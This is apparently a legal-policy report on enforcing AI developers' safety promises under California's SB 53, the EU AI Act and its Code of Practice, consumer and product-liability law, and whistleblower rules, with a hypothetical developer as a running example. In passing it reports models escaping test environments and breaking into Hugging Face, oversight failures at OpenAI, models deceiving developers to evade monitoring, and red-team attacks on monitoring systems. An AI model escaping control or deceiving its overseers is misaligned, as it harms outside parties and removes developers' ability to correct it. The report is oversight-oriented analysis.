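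If the OpenAI Foundation's directors ignored a reckless release, the attorney general of California or Delaware could sue them for neglecting the charity's mission. No regulator would have an agreement like California's with OpenAI to enforce against Anthropic's trustees for the same failure.

### Why one skipped test is hard to reach

Suppose Larkfield's charity still controls the company, and the charity's stated purpose is to develop AI safely for the public benefit. The company then releases a model above threshold T without safeguard S. The attorney general could argue that this betrayed the charity's purpose, but the directors would answer that the model helps hospitals and that they judged the remaining risk low. Courts generally let a charity's directors choose how to pursue its purpose, provided they act honestly and with care. One bad decision about a model is unlikely to prove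 that the directors abandoned the charity's purpose.

Selling the model to shareholders for a twentieth of its value would be much easier to challenge in court than skipping a safeguard. The charity would lose $19 billion in the sale, and a court could order its return. Skipping a safeguard takes no property from the charity and might even make its shares more valuable.

An agreement like OpenAI's only narrows this gap. California's memorandum doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework or require any particular test, so skipping one would not in itself be a breach. The attorney general would have a case if the board's minutes showed that the directors dropped the test to protect the share price. If the recorded reason was that Larkfield had to stay ahead of less careful rivals, the case would be much harder, because the directors could argue that this served the mission, even though it also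 served the shareholders.

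## How does European law treat a broken framework?

A developer that sells its models in Europe also has to answer to European regulators. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. The Act requires developers to control serious risks but, unlike SB 53, doesn't require them to follow their published frameworks. A broken framework is therefore mainly evidence that a company failed to control those risks. European consumer law comes closer to penalizing a company for breaking its promise.

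### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk," meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) gives the cutoff as 10^25 computing operations in training, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among these risks. The last two mostly fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

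Safety frameworks come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Article 55 doesn't mention the frameworks, but a developer can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to write a "state-of-the-art" framework and carry it out. For most risks, the framework must set measurable tiers and describe the safeguards each tier requires. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose how much risk they will accept, but must choose in advance so that they can't adjust the limit to suit a release. They can still revise the framework if they record what they changed and why.

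Before putting a model on the market, the signatory must fully assess its risks, and it may proceed only if they are acceptable under its own criteria. It must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify the decision to proceed and include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office receives the framework unredacted. It also receives the report unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. The public may see only summaries, which the Code requires only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

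At least once a year after releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must assess whether it has followed its framework and record any breaches and the reasons for them. If Larkfield had signed the Code and released a model above threshold T without safeguard S, it would have to record that breach. The Code wouldn't require Larkfield to send the assessment to the AI Office, but the office could ask for it.

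Signatories also have to report serious incidents after learning that their model was involved. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The usual limit in California is also 15 days.

### Who signed the Code?

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 organizations that signed the whole Code, including IBM and France's Mistral AI. The table shows the signing status of the twelve companies in METR's comparison of frameworks.

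| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the Commission's list | G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA |

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Meta must still comply with the Act, and it has to show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

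When the Commission confirmed the Code, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories would probably face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act partly supports this prediction, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Act doesn't specify whether a broken commitment would lower or raise the fine.

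### Would Larkfield break the Act?

If Larkfield released the model without safeguard S, it would break its commitment under the Code to carry out its framework. That wouldn't automatically violate the Act. Samwald and colleagues note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and departing from it presumably isn't conclusive evidence of a violation either. The Commission would have to show that Larkfield failed to reduce a systemic risk as Article 55 requires.

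Larkfield's framework would help the Commission a great deal, since the company itself had decided that a model this dangerous needed the filter. Larkfield's best answer would be that it had used a different safeguard that worked just as well, and without one it would have a weak case.

California would have an easier case, because under SB 53 it would only need to show that Larkfield departed from its framework. But the Commission can also act against a developer that promised very little, since Article 55 applies whatever the framework contains.

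The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, 3 percent is $60 million, or 60 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. For Anthropic, 3 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 alone would be about $489 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so it can fine a company for a careless mistake but not for an unavoidable one.

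The Commission can impose a fine of the same size on a company that gives it "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information." This rule appears alongside the duty to answer the Commission's formal requests, so it probably doesn't cover a false sentence on a website. But suppose the AI Office formally asks Larkfield how it monitors its tests, and Larkfield copies "We monitor every internal test run" from its framework into the reply. If Larkfield monitors only 80 percent of runs and should have known that, the Commission could fine it for the reply without proving that the gap was dangerous.

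The AI Office can also ask a developer to add safeguards or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the office cannot restrict models from the European market. Both are partly right, because the office makes a request and the Commission can fine a company that ignores it. If a developer offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. This would resemble an FTC consent order, and Larkfield could no longer drop safeguard S just by revising its framework.

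### When is breaking a code of conduct misleading?

The AI Act leaves Europe's consumer protection law in place. The main statute against deceptive business practices is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which each member state has written into its own law. Article 6(2)(b) of the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005) deals with companies that break codes of conduct. A company misleads consumers if:

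- it fails to keep a commitment in a code by which it has undertaken to be bound;
- the commitment is firm, not aspirational, and someone can verify whether the company kept it;
- the company indicated in its dealings with consumers that the code binds it; and
- the breach is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made.

Larkfield's promise about safeguard S is firm, and an outsider with access to the test results could verify whether Larkfield kept it. "We build for safety at every step" is aspirational. xAI does not make a firm commitment when it lists procedures it "may utilize", and it would be hard to verify whether OpenAI had "sufficiently minimized" a risk. The sentence about monitoring is a factual claim, so a regulator would more naturally use the directive's general ban on false information.

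Larkfield could argue that a framework it wrote for itself isn't a code of conduct, since the directive defines a code as rules for "traders," in the plural. But Osborne Clarke's *European Commission issues updated guidance* reports that the Commission considers even a company's internal codes relevant. Courts don't have to follow the Commission's guidance, though they often give it weight.

The EU's Code of Practice fits the definition more easily because many companies signed it and no law required them to. If Larkfield advertised that it had signed and then sold a model without sending the AI Office a report, it would be breaking a firm commitment that the office could easily check. Falsely claiming to have signed a code is worse, because the directive treats that claim as unfair even if it affected no one's decision.

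The last two requirements are the hardest for a regulator to meet. A framework on a research page may not be part of Larkfield's dealings with consumers, though a link to it from the subscription page probably would be. The regulator would also have to show that the missing filter was likely to affect an average subscriber's decision. The FTC faces the same difficulty with materiality. The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so the hospital couldn't use it. The FTC, however, can treat a business as a consumer.

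European regulators have punished a company for claims about technology that customers couldn't inspect. In 2016 Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million for misleading buyers about its diesel cars, which it had fitted with software to cheat emissions tests. Maximum fines have since risen. When authorities in several countries act together against a widespread violation, the maximum must be at least 4 percent of the company's revenue in those countries. If Larkfield's revenue there were $400 million, the maximum would be at least $16 million. Consumers can also seek compensation or cancel their contracts, and approved consumer groups can sue on their behalf.

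### What can an injured person argue?

The AI Act doesn't provide compensation for people injured by a model. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law to help them prove fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The best way for injured people to seek compensation may be the new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026.

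Under this directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, so the company's safety claims can raise the standard the product has to meet.

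Suppose Larkfield puts its model on sale in Belgium in January 2027, and the commuter is attacked in a Brussels station. The commuter could argue that Larkfield had told the public that no model this capable would be sold without the filter, so people were entitled to expect one. The test is what the public at large may expect, so it wouldn't matter that the commuter had never read the framework. Larkfield would answer that a research document isn't part of how it presented the chatbot, and that a chatbot isn't defective just because a criminal misused it.

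If the model was defective, Larkfield couldn't reduce its liability by pointing out that the attacker contributed to the harm. The commuter would still have to show that the missing filter made a difference, but the directive makes the case easier to prove. Once the commuter has made a plausible case, a court can order Larkfield to hand over evidence. The court can presume a defect if Larkfield refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. The commuter might argue that Article 55 of the AI Act is such a rule, but no court has decided this. Larkfield's framework couldn't count as one by itself because it isn't law.

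The directive covers only harm to individuals, such as injuries, damaged property and lost personal data. The hospital couldn't use it to recover the cost of repairing its network.

### Where enforcement stands

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues," and that models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has also opened a confidential whistleblower channel, so a Larkfield engineer could report the missing filter directly.

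MLex reported that by early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their models' break-ins over the summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Safety frameworks cover the same subjects, so the Commission will be able to compare the replies with what the companies have published.

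On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. It hasn't yet fined any developer under these rules. Before fining one, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The company can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

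### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic's strongest defense may be that the Act doesn't apply to what happened. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

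The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions," which arguably includes a test in which a model attacks a real company's systems. But the companies didn't intend to test their models on outsiders, and it is unclear whether an accident can turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told MLex that an escape shouldn't create a "regulatory black hole." That is a good argument for having the law cover escapes, but it is less persuasive as an interpretation of Article 2(8).

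The European Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the example of a model used in internal processes that are essential for providing a service to others. That example would fit a model that writes code for a company's products better than one the company is only testing.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, draws the dividing line at the point when a company starts using the model internally. Testing before then arguably falls outside the Act, while later use falls inside it unless the model exists solely for scientific research. Pistillo calls the question open but notes that SB 53 expressly covers internal use. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told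 MLex that the Commission's plan to decide case by case was "not enough for legal certainty."

A developer can't entirely avoid responsibility for the testing stage if it later sells the model. Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development, and signatories of the Code agree to manage risks both before and after release. If one of Larkfield's models escaped during an unmonitored test and Larkfield sold it six months later, the Commission could ask what the company had done about the risk during testing. If Larkfield never sold the model, the Commission would first have to establish that the research exemption didn't apply. The exemption wouldn't protect Larkfield if it had advertised to European consumers that it monitored every run, because consumer law has no exception for false claims about research.

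## How would anyone find and prove a false safety statement?

Before anyone can use these laws against Larkfield's sentence about monitoring, they have to learn that the company monitors only 80 percent of its test runs. A hospital using the chatbot can't tell, nor can a regulator reading the framework. The engineers who run the monitoring software know, but everyone else has to find out from them, from an outsider to whom Larkfield has given access, or through legal compulsion.

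### What can an employee report?

SB 53 added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This group would include Larkfield's monitoring engineers but probably not its sales staff or contractors. A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who was wrong about the coverage figure would still be protected if the mistake was reasonable.

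If Larkfield fired the engineer, the engineer could sue. Once the engineer showed that the report had contributed to the firing, Larkfield would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An older California statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior, so the sales staff have some protection too. But neither law lists journalists or watchdog groups as protected recipients, and an engineer who took the coverage figure to the Midas Project would take a serious risk.

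SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, but the SEC can pay them. Under a program that Congress created in 2010, a person whose original information leads to SEC sanctions of more than $1 million receives 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. If Larkfield had deceived investors about its monitoring and the SEC collected $20 million, the engineer would get between $2 million and $6 million. SEC rules also forbid companies from obstructing people who want to contact the agency. In July 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate employment agreements that they said required staff to waive these rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

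Anthropic's internal reporting process covers promises that no law enforces. Staff can anonymously report a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer go to the board. SB 53 might not protect an employee who told the Attorney General about the same breach, since breaking a purely voluntary commitment doesn't necessarily violate the statute. In the internal process, however, Anthropic investigates itself, and the public learns the result only if the company publishes it.

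Companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and revised an earlier risk rating because of it. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap before, so any statement it made in those months that assumed full coverage would have been wrong without anyone meaning to deceive. Under SB 53, a court would have to consider whether it was reasonable to miss the gap for so long.

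### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. It later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). About a week later, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it had fired them for a "breach of trust" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

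Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the dismissals had made their colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

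OpenAI has not said what the information was, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Neither account suggests that the researchers were exposing a false public statement.

SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is correct. METR is neither a government authority nor anyone's superior at OpenAI, so sharing concerns with it is not a protected disclosure. The researchers would have a better claim if they had raised the same concerns with their managers and could show that OpenAI fired them for it.

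### What METR found at Anthropic

An outside evaluator can check a company's statements against internal data, but only on terms the company accepts. For example, METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's earlier risk reports. In a review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that would have been hard to notice from the published summary alone.

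METR employees have also attacked companies' monitoring systems to test whether they work. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic, reported in March, and one at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee and reported in October. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both. Such a test is the most direct way for an outsider to check a statement like Larkfield's.

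From August 12 to October 29, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Such a check could test a promise like OpenAI's superalignment pledge.

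METR published its results on November 5. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Part of the evidence was a composite of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

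Readers can't check most of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. This was not typical of METR's work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the redactions mostly made no difference to the conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but had redacted nothing.

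Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. Anthropic refused a British parliamentary committee's request for the full text. White (2026), replying for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR and acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair then asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish something but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence.

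### Was Anthropic's August estimate misleading?

METR also reviewed Anthropic's public August risk report and thought the company had understated how much AI had accelerated its research. Anthropic had written that AI had sped up the research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR had read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

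The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR took the view that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic said on November 10 that it had met the threshold, but it based this on expected progress.

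If somebody sued over the August sentence, Anthropic could argue that the sentence matched its own best estimate, so it published an opinion it actually held. Its lengthy analysis of the question would help it show that the opinion was reasonable as well as sincere, as SB 53's good-faith exception requires. Anthropic also gave METR the private version, which it would be unlikely to do if that version were evidence of a deception.

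The other side could answer that a sincere opinion can still mislead through what it leaves out, as the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare*. Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" couldn't tell whether Anthropic's best guess was 1.2 or 1.97, and wouldn't know that the company thought it might already be above 2. Sharing the full picture with METR in confidence did not correct the public's impression. The strength of this argument depends partly on the rest of the report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic did acknowledge growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI.

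METR's November estimate doesn't show that the August sentence was false. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared progress in October 2026 with progress in an earlier period, whatever the cause of the change. If AI accounts for 80 percent of an increase from one to two, it would have raised the rate to about 1.8, still below two. But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI would give a higher number. METR's staff did not all agree on the estimate, and they wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

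Drafts and emails would be better evidence than another estimate. If Anthropic's researchers chose the wording because they thought their figure was too high, the sentence was a good-faith opinion that METR disputes. If they had written "roughly two" and someone changed it to draw less attention to the threshold, the sentence would look much more like a misleading statement. No public evidence shows which of these happened, or whether it was something in between.

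### What can officials demand?

A government can look for false safety statements without the company's permission. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model leaving its test environment and copying files from a stranger's server might not qualify. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so a watchdog group can't use them to check a company's claims.

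The California Attorney General's office learned of more than 80 incidents at OpenAI from the company itself. The office alleges in its complaint that OpenAI then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, which described selected incidents only at a high level. OpenAI's spokesperson has said that the company engaged constructively with the office.

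The missing details are important to the state's case. A count of 80 suggests that OpenAI's oversight often failed, but it doesn't show when, or what the company was telling the public that week. Dated logs would show whether an assurance of constant oversight was false on the day OpenAI gave it, and internal messages would show who knew.

If a company doesn't comply with a subpoena, the state has to ask a judge to enforce it, and the company can object that the demand is too broad or covers legally privileged material. Now that California has sued, it can also use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and its witnesses must answer questions under oath. Discovery and trial testimony have already revealed internal information about technology companies. New Mexico used employees' warnings to prove that Facebook knew it couldn't keep its promises, and the public learned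 at the Musk trial that OpenAI's safety committee had twice asked for delays.

Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that lawmakers can read what METR had to leave out.

### Redactions and records

Some redactions are easy to justify. A description of which test runs Larkfield fails to monitor would help an attacker, and might help a model that had learned to look for gaps. Sharing secrets with evaluators also carries some risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

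But the company decides what to redact, and the passages that would embarrass it may also be the ones that would help a competitor. SB 53 requires developers to justify the redactions in their published documents, but a reader can't test a justification without seeing the text. Evaluators also take a risk if they object. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

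Redactions are less of an obstacle in court. California law lets a company keep trade secrets out of evidence only if doing so would not "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice." Judges commonly let the other side's lawyers and experts read sensitive documents under an order not to share them. The difficulty, especially for investors, is getting a case to the stage where the company must hand over documents.

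Once a court has the documents, a company's compliance records may be the best evidence against it. Suppose Larkfield's software produces a weekly coverage report. The March 3 report shows that 80 percent of internal test runs were monitored, and an engineer emails it to the head of safety. On March 10 the head of safety approves a framework with the sentence "We monitor every internal test run." The report proves that the sentence was false, and the email comes close to proving scienter. If a software fault had made the report show 100 percent, the same records would be Larkfield's best defense.

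Companies often ask lawyers to run the investigation after an incident, hoping to keep the findings confidential, but courts can still order them to hand the findings over. In 2019, a hacker took data on about 100 million Capital One customers and credit card applicants. A federal court later ordered the bank to give the people suing it a report by the security firm Mandiant, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit.

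If Larkfield avoided measuring its coverage to reduce its legal risk, it would have no basis for the word "every," which is a problem under the FTC's substantiation doctrine, and little evidence that its belief was reasonable under SB 53. Deleting the reports after a lawsuit became likely would be worse, because a judge could tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to Larkfield.

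## Does liability make companies promise less?

Larkfield could also lower its legal risk by promising less in the first place. The argument that liability encourages this has three steps:

- Courts can more easily hold a company liable for a specific statement than for a vague one.
- Within broad limits, a company chooses how specific its framework is.
- A company that wants to avoid liability will therefore write a vaguer framework.

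Suppose Larkfield's lawyers replace the promise about safeguard S with "We apply appropriate safeguards to our most capable models." Larkfield could then release a model above threshold T without the filter and argue that it had kept its word. SB 53 gives the lawyers more reason to make this change. Senator Wiener said the bill made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, and enforceable promises are riskier to make. Negligence law adds to the risk. Kierans and colleagues argue that a developer's public promise to meet a safety standard helps to show that reasonable care requires meeting it.

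But the cost of keeping a promise may give a company a much stronger reason to drop it. In the railway station example, the filter would have cost Larkfield $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. Larkfield would want to drop safeguard S even if nobody could sue. Anyone who blames liability for a weaker framework therefore has to consider competition as well.

### Why a company might still be specific

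In an online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one commenter argued that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Another replied that the law also requires the largest developers to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments, so they can't stay silent. The first commenter answered that nothing requires companies to discuss the subject in podcasts or blog posts. The reply about frameworks is only partly convincing, because a developer can describe its "approach" to each required topic in very general terms.

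Customers and investors may reward specific promises. A hospital choosing between two chatbots learns more from a promise about safeguard S than from one about "appropriate safeguards." Climate targets provide some evidence. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu studied 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. Announcing a target had brought more favorable media coverage and better environmental scores. About 9 percent of the companies missed their targets and another 31 percent stopped mentioning them, but the researchers found no significant market reaction to the failures. If AI promises work the same way, companies have a good reason to make specific promises but little reason to keep them, which is an argument for liability.

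Silence also doesn't protect a company from negligence claims. If Larkfield deletes the promise and releases the same model, the injured commuter loses one piece of evidence but can still point to competitors' filters. Larkfield might also find it harder to show that it considered the danger carefully.

### What Anthropic changed

The best-documented example of a developer promising less is the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

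| | Version 2.1, March 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the policy | A "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | A "voluntary framework" |
| If required safeguards aren't ready | Use equivalent interim measures or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights | No general commitment to pause; delays in two situations, when Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards |
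| Protection against theft by states | Required for models that dramatically accelerate AI research | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Key materials from evaluations, with sensitive parts removed | An overall risk report every three to six months, with redactions |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote to the older promise let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. The 2023 version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency." Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024, almost a year before California enacted SB 53.

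In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. In the policy, Anthropic added that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

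Neither Anthropic nor Williams and Freund give legal risk as a reason for weakening the policy, and the timing does little to support it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, began pushing for it in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law. Anthropic had also moved its SB 53 obligations into a separate document by the time version 3.0 appeared, so weakening the voluntary policy did little to reduce its risk of fines under SB 53. Older laws against deception still applied to the voluntary policy, and a company preparing to sell shares has reason to remove promises it may not keep. But no public evidence shows that this influenced Anthropic, and competition is enough to explain the change.

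One reason for the rewrite resembles the liability argument. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic had imposed those consequences on itself, but a heavy legal penalty could discourage honest risk assessments in the same way.

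Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But Anthropic kept its existing protections and began publishing risk reports. Their view became more favorable as they studied the policy, because they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments a company won't follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the rewrite abandons many previous commitments. Both descriptions are fair. If Anthropic was never going to pause, the old promise would not have stopped a release, though it might have helped someone sue.

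### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. In April 2025 it replaced this rule with the "sufficiently minimize" standard. It also added an exception for competition, writing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that statement.

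To use the exception, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a system and judge that lowering its own requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Some of these conditions are easier to enforce than the promise they qualify. If OpenAI quietly lowered a requirement, it would break its commitment to acknowledge the change, and no court would have to decide what "sufficiently" means.

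OpenAI explained the exception by saying that a careless rival would raise risk in the world and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI didn't mention lawsuits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also emphasizes competition, arguing that when one lab weakens its standards, others have market incentives to follow.

OpenAI's separate document for SB 53, which promises "appropriate" safeguards, is better evidence that liability encourages vagueness. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements," so the company had a reason not to promise more.

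### Evidence from other fields

Securities researchers have studied whether the threat of litigation reduces voluntary disclosure, with mixed results. In *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (2009), Rogers and Van Buskirk examined companies involved in 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005 and found that they disclosed less after investors sued them. The lawsuits may be the reason, but companies in trouble may also have less they want to disclose.

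In *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2018), Bourveau, Lou and Wang studied laws that 23 states adopted between 1989 and 2005, which made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. Companies affected by the laws then issued more earnings forecasts and wrote longer discussions of their results. But Houston, Lin and colleagues found the opposite in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019), which compared companies affected by three legal changes with companies that were not. The affected companies issued more forecasts when they expected the risk of litigation to rise and fewer when they expected it to fall.

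One possible explanation is that investors sue over hidden bad news as well as over optimistic claims, so disclosing bad news early can protect a company. In that case, liability might lead AI developers to warn more and promise less. The 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus fit that pattern. But these studies probably apply better to risk estimates than to promises, because earnings depend partly on events outside a company's control, while Larkfield decides for itself whether to install safeguard S.

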